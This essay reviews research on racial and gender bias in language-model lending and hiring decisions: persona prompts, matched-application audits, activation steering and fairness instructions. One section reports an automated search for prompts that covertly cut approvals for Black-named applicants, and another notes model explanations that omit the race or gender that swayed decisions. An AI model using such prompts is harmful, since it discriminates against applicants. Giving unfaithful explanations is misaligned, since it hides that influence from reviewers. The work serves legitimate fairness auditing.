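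Cao, Sun and Yue see a gender stereotype in GPT-4o mini's results on household chores, which were worse in the male role and better in the female role than with no role. The scores suggest that there were 50 chores and that the model completed 23 in the male role, 26 with no role and 28 in the female role. Even if the male and female roles differed on only five chores, and the model completed all five only in the female role, McNemar's test would give p = 0.06. The result is compatible with a stereotype but could also be due to chance.

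### Gamblers and investors

Roles have a clearer effect when the task involves risk. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, Dubedy (2026) had GPT-4.1 play a simulated slot machine as a rich, middle-income or poor person. In each round, the model could bet or walk away, up to 50 rounds. It played 150 sessions in each role, on three machines with different odds. Sessions lasted an average of 37.4 rounds in the poor role, 7.8 in the middle-income role and 1.1 in the rich role.

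The figure for the rich role includes the model's decisions to stop. The published counts imply that the model placed only 16 bets in 150 sessions in this role and usually left without playing. In the poor role, its bets averaged 6.74 dollars, or 13.5 percent of its starting balance.

This gap can't be attributed entirely to the labels "rich" and "poor", because the prompts also gave the players different goals and balances. The rich player had 10,000 dollars and the goal "Preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk." The poor player had 50 dollars and an instruction to "take calculated risks". A model that only followed these goals would also have stopped early when rich and played on when poor. Dubedy argues that the prompts did not specify such long sessions, and suggests that GPT-4.1 may have learned how wealth affects people's choices or be completing a stereotype. Giving both players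 the same goal would show how much the wealth label adds.

When the prompt set no goal, a poorer role made models more cautious. Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, used a questionnaire that the broker Charles Schwab gives to investors. They changed only the first line of the prompt, for example to "Suppose you are an individual with below average wealth", and ran each version 100 times. A higher score means a greater tolerance for risk:

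| Role | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual investor | 24.7 | 20.0 | 19.7 |
| Risk-averse | 11.4 | 9.7 | 9.0 |
| Below-average wealth | 13.2 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Above-average wealth | 29.6 | 31.0 | 30.8 |
| In their 20s | 29.9 | 24.1 | 23.3 |
| In their 50s | 19.9 | 21.1 | 15.2 |
| No investing experience | 9.6 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

Telling a model that it had below-average wealth lowered its risk score about as much as telling it that it was risk-averse, and slightly more for Gemini and Llama. Some of this drop is reasonable, since poorer people can afford to lose less. But two of the five risk questions ask what the investor knows about investing and which investments they have owned. The prompt did not include this information, so the model had to guess it from the person's wealth or age. The same problem arises when a persona leaves out details that a loan form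 asks for.

Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Risk-taking AI-Assistants suitably represent entities*, tested gender with a standard set of ten choices between lotteries. In choice number *i*, the options are:

- safer: 2.00 dollars with probability *i*/10, otherwise 1.60 dollars
- riskier: 3.85 dollars with probability *i*/10, otherwise 0.10 dollars

At the fourth choice (*i* = 4), the safer option pays $1.76 on average and the riskier one $1.60. At the fifth, the averages are $1.80 and $1.98. Someone who cares only about the average payoff therefore switches to the riskier option at the fifth choice, and a cautious person switches later.

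The prompt told each model that it was a man or a woman, with the female role worded as "a woman. A female human." Each role had 35 trials. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek Reasoner were more cautious when told they were women, while Grok 3 may have been less cautious. Results for the Llama models varied. The assigned gender did not affect GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, which mostly chose the option with the higher average value. An instruction to be highly cautious had the opposite effect on the chat version of DeepSeek, which took more risks.

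Mazyaki and colleagues consider sensitivity to gender useful because they want an assistant to be able to represent its user's attitude to risk. The same sensitivity would be a problem in a credit agent.

### Playing a person and judging one

These experiments reveal associations that a model can act on, but they don't show that it applies them when assessing an applicant. A model told to "Answer as a woman" can hardly comply without using whatever it associates with women. When asked to "Assess this woman's application," it has her record to work from and no reason to generalize about women. Training against discrimination might also affect assessments of applicants more than answers given in a persona.

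In the two wealth experiments, GPT-4.1 gambled when assigned a poor persona, while GPT-4o gave cautious answers. One therefore cannot predict from these results whether a model would describe a low-income applicant as reckless or careful.

*Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025) is closer to the case of an applicant persona, because its first experiment had models describe other people. Models read a short profile and labelled the person a risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse investor. Two models tended to label men risk-loving and women risk-averse, and they labelled older people risk-averse more often. These associations can therefore also appear when models describe other people, although the models had to guess because the question offered no "can't tell" option.

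### Names, labels and interviews

In their comparison of surnames, labels and interviews, Lutz and colleagues counted "marked words" in the models' self-descriptions. These words appear significantly more often for one group than for a reference group of white people or men. For Black women they included "strength" and "resilience", and for Hispanic men "salsa" and "family".

The researchers then measured how unevenly these words were spread across 15 groups. The regression for Llama 3.3 70B implies these standard deviations between the groups' word counts, where a lower number means more equal treatment:

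| Wording | Implied spread |
|---|---|
| "You are a Hispanic woman" | 14.3 |
| A person of race "Hispanic" and gender "female" | 10.6 |
| An interview that mentions "a Hispanic woman" | 9.0 |
| A person named "Ms. Garcia" | 8.4 |

The label with a value, the format closest to a loan form, gave less uneven results than the plain phrase but more uneven results than a surname or an interview. The other four models also gave less uneven results with surnames and interviews.

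In the most extreme case, the prompt's wording changed the language of the answer. All the prompts were in English, but when they began with "Think of a Hispanic" woman, man or nonbinary person, OLMo 2 32B wrote 98.8 percent of the self-descriptions in another language. When the prompts used surnames or the interview format, it wrote all of them in English.

Neither interviews nor names are a dependable fix for stereotyping. Llama 3.1 8B answered in a language other than English slightly more often when given an interview than when assigned a role directly. Gemma 3 27B often refused to play the part in interviews, in some combinations every time, and the researchers excluded those answers from the word counts. Models also misread some surnames common among Black Americans, and portrayed a "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" as a history enthusiast from Paris. Replacing "female" with "Ms. Garcia" on a loan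 form would still reveal the applicant's sex and add a clue to her ethnicity.

### What a job title brings with it

The results from company reports are good evidence that a job role, together with its instructions, can make a model stricter or more lenient about the same facts. This can change the gap between two groups' approval rates even if the model applies no stereotype. Suppose men's credit scores average 10 points above a lender's cut-off and women's average 5 points above it, both with a standard deviation of 10. The lender approves 84 percent of men and 69 percent of women, a ratio of 0.82. If a "risk manager" role lowers everyone's score by 10 points, the rates fall to 50 and 31 percent, and the ratio falls to 0.62. The lender's system would then miss the four-fifths benchmark it had met before, although every applicant's score fell by the same amount.

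The evidence that job titles introduce stereotypes about applicants is much weaker. They may do so through the kind of person a model associates with a job. In the experiment with invented people, GPT-5 strongly linked occupation with gender, and an expert role did not reduce such associations. A title like "loan officer" might therefore imply a sex or class, and with it an attitude to risk. Researchers have observed separate parts of this process, but not the whole process.

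Cao, Sun and Yue found that assigned jobs affected models' performance on household chores, but the effects varied by model. GPT-4o mini did worst as a labourer, DeepSeek V3 improved as a doctor, and Qwen3 did best as a student and worse as a developer. Bini, Cong and colleagues report that prompting models to make rational decisions reduces biases, but they studied errors in economic reasoning rather than stereotypes about groups.

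To find out whether "risk analyst" imports a stereotype, a lender would have to change the role and the applicant's group in the same experiment. Apart from mortgage tests that cast the model as a compliance examiner, the research on job roles changes only the role. The quantity of interest is

(men's approval rate − women's approval rate, with the analyst role) − (the same gap with a neutral role)

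calculated from matched applications. As the example with the risk manager shows, even this difference could come from strictness alone. The lender would also need to compare the underlying scores. If the role lowers the scores of otherwise identical male and female applications by the same amount, it is only stricter. If it lowers the women's scores more, it has changed how the model treats sex.

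## Lending audits that change only the applicant's group

Several research groups have given language models loan applications that differ only in the applicant's race or gender. None of these tests includes a written persona, so they provide a baseline for measuring what a persona adds to a gap between applicant groups. Some audits found higher interest rates for Black applicants, and others found no consistent difference.

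### Race stated in the application

Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, stated the applicant's race explicitly in the prompt. They tested five open models that were current in July 2024 on 197 mortgage applicants, simulated using statistics from real applications in one Federal Reserve district. Each prompt cast the model as a loan officer and listed the applicant's race, income, credit score, loan amount, debt-to-income ratio, and loan-to-value ratio. The model then gave an interest rate. A shorter version of the prompt listed only race and credit score.

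The table shows how much more the models charged Black applicants than otherwise identical white ones, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

| Model | Gap with credit score only | Gap with full profile | Full profiles with different rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59 | 5 | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13 | 32 | 17% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 20 | 14 | 23% |
| Command R | −97 | 23 | 35% |
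| Command R+ | 10 | 16 | 42% |

With the full profile, all five models charged Black applicants more on average. A gap of 14 basis points would cost about 400 dollars in the first year on the average loan of 285,000 dollars. Cook and Kazinnik compare their results with a study of real mortgages, which found a gap of 6.5 basis points after accounting for similar financial details. Four of the five models had a larger gap than that study found.

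The extra cost fell unevenly. Llama 3.1 70B gave identical rates for 83 percent of the profiles, so its average of 32 basis points came entirely from the other 34 applicants. Their rates differed by about 185 basis points on average, or nearly two percentage points. A lender that checked only a handful of applications could easily miss these differences.

Cook and Kazinnik conclude that more financial information narrows the racial gap. In their table, the gap narrowed for three models but grew for Llama 3.1 70B and Command R+. Which group fared better could also depend on the question. When Mistral was given only a credit score, it charged low-scoring Black applicants more than low-scoring white applicants but was more confident about approving the Black applicants.

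The researchers ran the models at temperature zero, a setting meant to make a model give the same answer every time, and attributed every difference in rates to race. They did not test an irrelevant change for comparison, though changing any word might alter an answer. But random changes would raise rates about as often as lower them. With the full profile, the average difference ignoring direction was almost the same as the average counting direction (32.4 against 32 basis points for Llama 3.1 70B), so nearly all the differences went against the Black applicant. This is good evidence that race had a real effect on the rates these models gave.

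Another version of the prompt replaced the applicant's race with their university, either Howard, a historically Black university, or Brigham Young, which has very few Black students. The gaps with the full profile shrank to between 1 and 16 basis points. Almost all Brigham Young students belong to the Mormon church, so the models could also have been responding to religion.

Cook and Kazinnik also varied the loan officer's race, so theirs is one of the few experiments to change both the model's role and the applicant's group. When Mistral had the full profile, its gap was 14 basis points as a white officer, 9 as a Latino officer and 7 as a Black officer. When it had only a credit score, it charged Black applicants 31 basis points more as a white officer and 37 less as a Black officer. The role had much more influence when the model had little information about the applicant.

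### The format of the record

Loan data usually come in tables, which a lender has to turn into text for a language model. In *Accept or Deny?* (2025), Azime, Kanubala and colleagues tested whether the format of that text affects fairness. They gave ten open models loan records from Ghana, Germany and the United States in several formats, including labels with values ("sex: female"), short phrases ("sex is female") and whole sentences ("A 32-year-old female is applying for a loan"). They report that phrases and sentences could improve predictions but also widened the gaps between men and women.

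The researchers compared real men and women whose finances also differed, so this was not a matched-pair test. Among other things, they measured the gap in approval rates between men and women who deserved a loan. With labels and values, the largest gap for any language model was 17 percentage points, for Gemma 2 27B on the American data. But a baseline that guessed at random had gaps of 35 points on the American data and 38 on the German. Random guesses can't favour either sex, so a gap of 17 points is weak evidence that a model does.

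A gap of zero can be equally misleading, because rules that approved or refused everyone also had no gap, and the language models often came close to doing one or the other. None of the models predicted repayment from labels and values as well as a simple logistic regression. The German data also do not reliably record the borrowers' sex.

The study therefore gives little guidance on which format is fairest, but it gives a reason to keep the format constant in an audit. A persona turns a form into prose, so a lender that compared decisions based on a persona with decisions based on the bare form would be changing the format as well as adding guesses. A plain prose version of the same facts would be a better baseline.

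### Names, and noise across six groups

In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) signalled race and gender only through names. They wrote short profiles, including twelve loan applications, without pronouns, ages or places. Each profile appeared under six kinds of name, male and female for each of White, Black and Hispanic. In the lending task, Claude Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B approved or refused each loan and chose an interest tier from 1 (the best) to 5. Each model was tested with five versions of the prompt. The researchers repeated identical calls two or three times to measure noise.

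In an earlier draft, Morla and colleagues compared the spread between the highest and lowest of the six groups' scores to the difference between two calls with identical input. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, which they took as a sign of substantial disparity.

The comparison was misleading because the extremes of six numbers usually lie further apart than two numbers from the same source. If F(x) is the probability that a score is at most x, the average spread of k independent scores is

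E[R_k] = ∫ [1 − F(x)^k − (1 − F(x))^k] dx

For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores is 1.128σ for two scores and 2.534σ for six, a ratio of 2.25. If the noise in a model's interest tiers had a standard deviation of 0.4, the average gap would be 0.45 tiers for two identical calls and 1.01 tiers for six, even if the model ignored the names. The ratio of 2.4 in the draft was only about 7 percent higher than noise alone would produce.

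Approval decisions are also more likely to differ through noise alone when an audit compares more calls. If noise makes a model approve an application 90 percent of the time, two calls will disagree in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 percent of cases, and six calls will not all agree in 1 − 0.9⁶ − 0.1⁶ = 47 percent. An auditor who compared these percentages could mistake noise for discrimination.

Morla and colleagues corrected this by comparing the six-group spread with the spread that noise would produce across six calls. With no disparity, the corrected ratio should be close to 1. In Claude Haiku's lending results it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, which suggests that the method overestimates noise on the coarse five-tier scale. For their main test, which needs no noise estimate, they shuffled the group labels within each profile 10,000 times and counted how often the shuffled groups' averages were as far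 apart as the real ones.

None of the ten lending tests showed a consistent group difference after correction for the number of tests. In one of them, Llama's corrected ratio was 2.40, but no group did consistently better or worse across the profiles. Llama's answers also varied so little between repeated runs that the noise in the ratio's denominator was very small. Four hiring tests showed a consistent difference, with white men's names scoring lowest by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100.

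With twelve profiles and three repeats, the test would detect a shift of 0.8 noise standard deviations in one group's scores 92 percent of the time, but a shift of 0.5 only 48 percent of the time. For Haiku, the larger shift is roughly a third of an interest tier. Haiku also approved 94 percent of the borderline applications, which left little room for its approvals to differ between groups. Llama approved 56 percent and still showed no consistent difference.

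Each decision came from a single model call. One version of the prompt described a panel with an advocate and a sceptic, but the same model played both parts in one reply. The benchmark therefore can't show what happens when one agent reads another's description of the applicant.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, gave the same twelve lending profiles to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, under 40 different names, and also tested hiring and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In lending, applications with Black names scored 0.045 points higher than those with White names on a scale from 1 to 5 (95 percent interval 0.016 to 0.074). This difference would have been significant as a single test, but even if it is real, it is tiny and favours Black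 applicants.

Models in Vohra and Ravikiran's audit treated applications equally when they saw them one at a time, and it is unlikely that they did so because they recognized the audit. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked the models to explain the purpose of earlier requests in their own words, the models described 89 percent of the side-by-side comparisons of identical applications as fairness tests, but none of the single applications.

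### Equal approvals and racial associations inside the model

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Bank of England researchers Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) examined the internals of Gemma 3 12B, which treated Black and White mortgage applicants similarly. They gave the model 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the applicant had a White-associated or Black-associated name. It approved 27.27 percent of the White versions and 27.13 percent of the Black ones. Decisions differed in only 22 pairs, with 12 favouring the White name and 10 the Black name (McNemar p = 0.83). These counts make a gap larger than about 0.75 percentage points in either direction unlikely.

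The researchers then changed the model's internal calculations. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers for the next. Tripathy and Buckmann subtracted the numbers for each White version from those for its Black version and averaged the differences over all pairs. They added a multiple of this average, μ, while the model was assessing another application:

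h′ = h + αμ

Here h is the original list of numbers in a layer and α is the strength of the push. In a test on 32 approved applications with White names, a push of strength 40 in some of the middle layers turned almost all the approvals into refusals, although the text stayed the same. Pushing refused applications with Black names in the opposite direction turned far fewer refusals into approvals. A second model, Qwen 2.5 14B, also treated the names equally, but in that model the push worked best on applications with Black names.

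The model therefore contains information related to race that can change a decision when amplified. But the amplification was extreme, since the average difference between the groups was about 1 percent of the size of the model's internal numbers, and a strength of 40 raised it to around 40 percent. As a control, the researchers used differences between names of the same race, which changed far fewer decisions. Those differences were smaller, however, so the control pushes were weaker. A random push of equal size would have been a stricter control.

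Cook and Kazinnik used a similar technique to reduce bias. With the full profile, it cut the average difference in interest rates from 14 to 3.9 basis points for Mistral and from 32.4 to 9.5 for Llama 3.1 70B. They apparently chose the technique's best strength for each model using the same profiles they used to measure the improvement, so the benefit for new applicants might be smaller.

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) distinguishes between a model's associations and its decisions. A model may link a surname to an elite university without favouring that surname in later decisions. In ordinary use, Gemma's approvals were equal across surnames. The practical question is whether a lender's prompt could cause the association to affect decisions.

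Tripathy and Buckmann had another model search for instructions that would lower approvals for Black names without mentioning race. They ran the search four times and tested the winning prompt from each on 500 new pairs.

| Quality the prompt told the model to look for | Prompt mentions names | White names approved | Black names approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Social credibility" | Yes | 37.6% | 10.0% |
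| "Socio-geographic coherence" | Yes | 24.4% | 2.8% |
| "Professional pedigree" | No | 15.6% | 7.8% |
| Fit with an "established mold" | No | 19.6% | 17.8% |

The two largest gaps came from prompts that told the model to consider the applicant's name. The search also rewarded prompts for widening the gap, so a lender's ordinary instructions would probably have a smaller effect.

The "professional pedigree" prompt, which instructed the model to judge the applicant's career, is the closest to an applicant persona. The applications contained no job or work history. The model approved 78 White versions and 39 Black ones, a difference that would arise by chance less than once in a thousand tests. Since only the names differed, they must have influenced how the model filled in the missing history or applied the instruction. Nobody has tested whether a request for "risk tolerance" has the same effect,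 but this result is a good reason to do so.

### Why the audits disagree

The audits signal race in different ways, and each signal also conveys information other than race. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), for example, signals race through the applicant's neighbourhood, and changes the area's relative income along with its share of minority residents.

| Signal | What else it may convey | Result in lending |
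|---|---|---|
| Stated race | Little | Cook and Kazinnik: rates 5 to 32 basis points higher for Black applicants |
| University | Religion | Cook and Kazinnik: rates 1 to 16 basis points higher |
| Name | Social class, familiarity, immigration | Morla and colleagues, Vohra and Ravikiran, Tripathy and Buckmann: no consistent difference |

Models also identify a user's race more reliably from some signals than from others. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared several signals in requests for medical, salary and legal advice. When asked to infer the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99.3 percent of the time if the prompt stated their race, but only 8.6 to 35.6 percent of the time from a first name. In eight of nine combinations of model and task, at least two signals produced significant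 racial gaps in opposite directions.

The names may have signaled race too weakly, but that probably explains only part of why the name audits found so little. When Morla and colleagues tested whether models could tell race from the names in their study, the models they asked identified the intended race every time, and Gemma's internal numbers differed more between races than within them. Models can evidently detect race from some names, even if they don't always do so.

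Part of the disagreement between the two kinds of audit may also come from the choice of models. Of the five models that Cook and Kazinnik measured, the name audits tested only Llama 3.1 8B. It showed no consistent difference by name, and when race was stated and the profile was full, its gap of 5 basis points was the smallest of the five.

Newer models may also behave differently. Vohra and Ravikiran cite *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), an audit with 24,024 pairs of fictitious job candidates, as evidence that the direction of bias reversed between older and newer models. In lending, the tests of newer models used names, while Cook and Kazinnik stated race, so the audits can't separate the effect of a model's age from the effect of how race was conveyed. Running the stated-race prompts on current models would separate the two effects.

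The outcomes also differ in precision. An audit that measures interest rates can detect a gap of 14 basis points, but the same gap might never move an applicant between five tiers or turn an approval into a refusal. A model can therefore approve two groups equally often and still recommend higher interest rates for one of them.

Finally, Cook and Kazinnik relied on a temperature of zero to limit random variation in the model's answers, whereas Morla and colleagues repeated their calls. Even at temperature zero, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same score on only 97.3 percent of repeated calls. Claude Haiku, whose temperature Morla and colleagues could not set, did so on 34.8 percent. When a model varies that much, an auditor can learn almost nothing about bias from a single pair of answers.

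### What a persona could change

Equal treatment in these audits does not show that a system will treat groups equally when it adds a persona. Gemma's approval gap rose from 0.1 to 7.8 percentage points when the prompt asked about a quality missing from the application, as a persona prompt does.

A persona could also strengthen a weak signal of an applicant's group. Tonneau and colleagues found that models' advice was more closely related to the race they inferred than to the race the prompt was meant to convey. If a persona writer inferred an applicant's background from her name and wrote it down, later agents would see that background stated instead of only hinted at. None of the lending audits tested this.

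Such an effect would be easier to detect because the two versions of an application rarely got different decisions without a persona. Among the 1,500 Gemma pairs, only the Black version was refused in 12 and only the White version in 10 (p = 0.83). Suppose a lender added a persona and it caused 30 more refusals, all of Black versions whose White versions were still approved. The split would then be 42 against 10, with a p-value below 0.0001. The approval gap would be only about two percentage points, but it would be very unlikely to be noise.

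## Trials of instructions to be fair

A lender that finds a gap between groups could add a sentence to the prompt telling the model to be fair. Tamkin and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic started this line of research in 2023, and such a sentence worked well in their short invented cases. Later trials have had mixed results. In mortgage lending, one instruction closed a racial gap in approvals, while others made gaps larger.

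### One sentence in a mortgage prompt

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model since replaced, on 1,000 real mortgage applications from 2022. The public records omit credit scores, so the researchers added a score of 640, 715 or 790. They also labelled the applicant Black or white, which made six versions of each application. The model decided whether to approve the loan and chose an interest rate between 3 and 10 percent, in half-point steps. The paper's August 2025 version and the researchers' slides for a January 2026 conference give the same main figures.

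Without a fairness instruction, the model approved the Black versions 8.5 percentage points less often and recommended interest rates 35 basis points higher. Lowering a white applicant's credit score by about 120 points would have reduced approvals by the same amount, and lowering it by about 30 points would have raised the rate by the same amount. Both gaps were wider for applicants with low scores. Seven other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also recommended higher rates for Black applicants, by 7 to 47 basis points.

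The researchers then put "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each of the two questions and ran all 6,000 prompts again. They estimated the remaining gap as

β_B + β_M×B

where β_B is the gap without the instruction and β_M×B is the change that the instruction makes to it. For interest rates, this is 35.2 − 21.4 = 13.8 basis points, so the instruction removed about 60 percent of the gap. The approval gap disappeared at all three credit scores.

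A second instruction, to "comply with the Fair Lending Act and ECOA", did less. (ECOA is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main US law against discrimination in lending.) The regression results also show how each instruction changed the treatment of each group:

| | "Use no bias" | Comply with the law |
|---|---|---|
| Approval gap (8.5 points before) | None | 2.4 points |
| Interest-rate gap (35 basis points before) | 14 | 25 |
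| Change in white approval rate | +0.2 points | −4.2 points |
| Change in Black approval rate | +8.8 points | +1.9 points |
| Change in white interest rates | −11 basis points | +18 basis points |
| Change in Black interest rates | −32 basis points | +8 basis points |

The legal wording narrowed the approval gap mainly by making the model refuse more white applicants, and it raised interest rates for everyone. Black borrowers would pay more than before, but a lender that looked only at the gaps would see a partial success.

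Treating applicants equally also differs from not knowing their race. When Bowen and colleagues left race out of the prompt, the average rate was 5 basis points above the rate for applicants labelled white and 30 below the rate for those labelled Black. The "no bias" instruction brought Black applicants' rates to within about 2 basis points of the race-free level, but lowered white applicants' rates to about 16 below it. The same instruction might also have lowered rates in a race-free prompt, but the paper does not report that test.

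*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a Qwen model and a GPT model. Instructions not to discriminate, or to ignore race and gender, mostly reduced bias. But these instructions also moved the answers further from those the models gave when they did not have the race and gender information, and often changed how readily the models said yes.

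Bowen and colleagues ran the prompt without the instruction again in July 2024, three months after the first run. The approval gap had grown from 8.5 to 13.5 points and the rate gap from 35 to 44 basis points. A change of that size could hide the effect of an instruction or be mistaken for one, so a lender comparing two prompts should run them at the same time.

Omitting race may do more than telling the model to disregard it. In a separate sample of 1,000 approved loans with real credit scores, the model's rates were 43 basis points higher for Black borrowers with similar credit when the prompt stated each borrower's race. When the prompt omitted race, the difference was 5.5 basis points and not statistically significant. These prompts contained no names or cities. In the main sample, distinctively Black names raised rates by 10 basis points, and living in the city with the state's largest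 Black population share raised them by 6. The researchers did not test the fairness instruction against the effects of names or cities, or on any model except GPT-4 Turbo.

### Three instructions and four small models

The mortgage audit in *Hidden in the Reasons* had much less encouraging results. The researchers took 8,373 real applications from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents in five US states. They paired each with a copy set in a mostly white neighbourhood with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's finances were identical in both versions. The prompt included the neighbourhood's relative income and percentage of minority residents, but not the applicant's race.

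Four small open models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters each, assessed every pair under four prompts. The first had no fairness instruction. The second told the model to be fair and follow the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and the third told it to judge only the applicant's finances and disregard the neighbourhood. The fourth gave the model the role of a fair-lending compliance examiner and warned that letting neighbourhood demographics influence a decision would be illegal.

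Without an instruction to be fair, three of the models refused the minority-neighbourhood versions clearly more often than the copies. The gap was largest for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama 3.1 8B refused about 55 percent of the original applications and 34 percent of the copies, a difference of 20.6 percentage points. The table shows the gap in refusal rates in percentage points, averaged over the 15 combinations of state and group.

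| Model | No instruction | Judge only the finances | Compliance examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance 8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.6 | Near 0 | 1.8 |

The instruction to judge only the finances halved the gap for Llama 3.1 8B and did little for the other models. The examiner role widened the gap for three of the four models. The general instruction to be fair raised Qwen's gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points, the largest increase in the study.

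Some of these changes are too small to interpret. The averages give every combination equal weight, but Black neighbourhoods in California have only 44 pairs. A single changed decision there moves the average by 0.15 points, so two could account for the whole improvement in Qwen's gap under the examiner role. The halving for Llama 3.1 8B and the increase for Qwen under the general instruction are much too large to explain this way.

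The models also had to explain each refusal by choosing from nine reason codes, the standard categories that US mortgage lenders report, such as "collateral" or "credit history". The researchers compared the codes in pairs where the model refused both versions. Mistral refused the two versions about equally often, but gave more reasons for the minority-neighbourhood version. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons, compared with 2.56 for the paired version, and chose "other" in 51 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent.

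Some of the reasons given for refusals had no basis in the application. The prompt contained no credit history, yet Llama-Open-Finance cited it for 53 percent of the refused applications from Black neighbourhoods in Georgia and 46 percent of their white-neighbourhood copies. Without an instruction, Llama 3.1 8B showed no difference in how often it cited credit history. Telling it to disregard the neighbourhood halved its gap in refusals, but it then cited credit history significantly more often for the minority versions in 10 of the 15 combinations.

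Instructions also made some reasons for refusal vaguer. Across 60 combinations of model, state and group from the four models, the minority versions received "other" significantly more often in 20 without an instruction, 35 with the general instruction and 29 with the examiner role. With the general instruction, Qwen gave applicants from Black neighbourhoods in Illinois fewer reasons than their white-neighbourhood copies, but chose "other" for 68 percent of them, compared with 42 percent of the copies. Unlike a high debt ratio, "other" gives applicants nothing specific to correct. The comparison between prompts is imperfect because an instruction also changes which pairs have both applications refused.

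The study's design may have weakened the instructions. The researchers put them in the system message, which sets a model's general behaviour, but used a single chat format for all four models instead of the formats their developers had trained them on. The models still answered as requested, but the system message may have influenced them less than usual. The applications also did not include credit scores or savings, which may have made the neighbourhood figures more influential. Real lenders had refused all of the applications, so the gaps might be different among typical applicants.

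### Fairness instructions in hiring

Hiring studies test more directly whether these instructions still work in a different setting. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models 111 résumés for information-technology jobs and changed only the names and pronouns. They tried four instructions, from a short reminder that discrimination is illegal to several paragraphs on equal opportunity, and averaged the results.

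In a simple version of the task, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and text about the company's culture from its careers page. With material from Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. Gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, although one of the instructions prohibited favouring disadvantaged groups.

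Asking the three larger models for a short explanation before the answer removed the racial gap in the Meta setting, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only about the top tenth of candidates. For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, but none of its explanations mentioned either. Someone reading a credit agent's stated reasons might therefore miss a similar influence.

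Stricter selection may explain part of the increase. Mistral accepted 87 percent of candidates in the simple setting and 40 percent in the realistic one. If candidates' scores follow a normal distribution, the same small advantage for one group produces a gap about 1.8 times as large at 40 percent acceptance as at 87 percent. Mistral's gap grew more than fivefold, so the added text probably widened it too.

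The main results come from experiments that included an anti-bias instruction in every condition. They show that bias can persist despite an instruction, but not how large it would have been without one. The instructions might have reduced a larger gap, had no effect or even caused some of the favouritism. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* provides a partial check because its prompts contained no fairness instruction. Nine of the 13 models released since 2024 still favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points, so a gap in that direction can occur without an instruction.

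A later study, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), compared scores with and without a fairness instruction. It tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, on 60 Japanese-style résumés with 12 pairs of male and female names. Without the instruction, résumés with women's names scored 0.162 points higher on a scale from 1 to 10. The instruction told the models to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name. The estimated reduction in the gap was 0.023 points, with a 95 percent interval from a reduction of 0.068 to an increase of 0.021. The instruction might therefore have removed up to about two fifths of the gap, or none of it.

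Replacing the name with a placeholder removed almost the whole gap because the male and female prompts were then identical. But GPT-4o refused to answer 42 percent of the placeholder prompts, so even a simple change like this needs testing before use.

Smaller models have also responded badly to fairness instructions. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025), hiring decisions favoured white and Asian applicants over Black and Latino ones. Adding "Do not discriminate against applicants based on race, gender, or religion" more than doubled the measured bias. Some versions of a sentence calling it "very important" to avoid being influenced by these traits appeared to reduce bias, but only because the model accepted far fewer people. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) compared several published methods of reducing bias through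 prompts and found none that worked consistently across models.

### Why the trials disagree

The most obvious difference between the two mortgage studies is model size. GPT-4 Turbo is much larger than the four models in *Hidden in the Reasons* and may follow instructions better, but no one has tested this by giving small and large models the same mortgage applications and instructions. Size is also an incomplete explanation. In the hiring results, gaps remained in GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet despite instructions, and the instruction to judge only the finances had opposite effects on two small mortgage models of nearly the same size, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

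The same model can also behave differently in different tasks. Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black names in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* but refused more mortgages in minority neighbourhoods. Gemma 3 12B treated Black and white names equally in the mortgage test by Tripathy and Buckmann, but favoured Black candidates when Karvonen and Marks added company details, despite their instructions to be fair. An instruction's success in one task is therefore weak evidence that it will work in another, even with the same model.

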